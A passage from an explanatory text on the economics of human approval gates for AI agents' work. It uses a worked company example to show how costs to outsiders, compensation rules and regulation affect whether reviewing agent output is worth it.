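These comparisons count only the company's gains and losses. Suppose the company chooses the best design in the table, which leaves half the features unreviewed. Reviewing that half too would cost $10,000 of the experts' own work and save the company only $2,000, so the company has no reason to do so. But if errors in those features also cost customers $9,000 a week, the reviews would prevent $11,000 of losses in total, and skipping them would leave the company and its customers together $1,000 worse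 off.

Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents' actions. Catalini and colleagues warn about the incentive to release unchecked work. That incentive is stronger when outsiders bear much of the harm.

Outsiders can also lose from an approval gate. If the experts' own work includes a payment system that would save customers $2,000 a week on top of what the company earns from it, the extra reviews cost $12,000 in total and are no longer worth doing. Delays can also hurt outsiders, as when a patient waits until Friday for a doctor to approve a medical letter that the AI wrote correctly on Monday. A fair comparison has to include the effects on outsiders under both designs.

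If the company had to compensate customers for their $9,000 in losses, it would have a reason to review the other half of the features. But this works only if customers can trace the harm to the company and the company can afford to pay. A leak of personal data may hurt people years later, when nobody can tell which change caused it.

Where compensation is unlikely to work, a government or a customer's contract could require approval for certain kinds of output. *When Agents Act Unwatched* suggests concentrating human attention on actions that have serious consequences, are hard to reverse, are highly uncertain or affect people other than the user who assigned the task. At a multiple of 2, requiring approval for every change would cost the example company $24,400 a week, compared with $10,000 if the rule covered only repairs and features.
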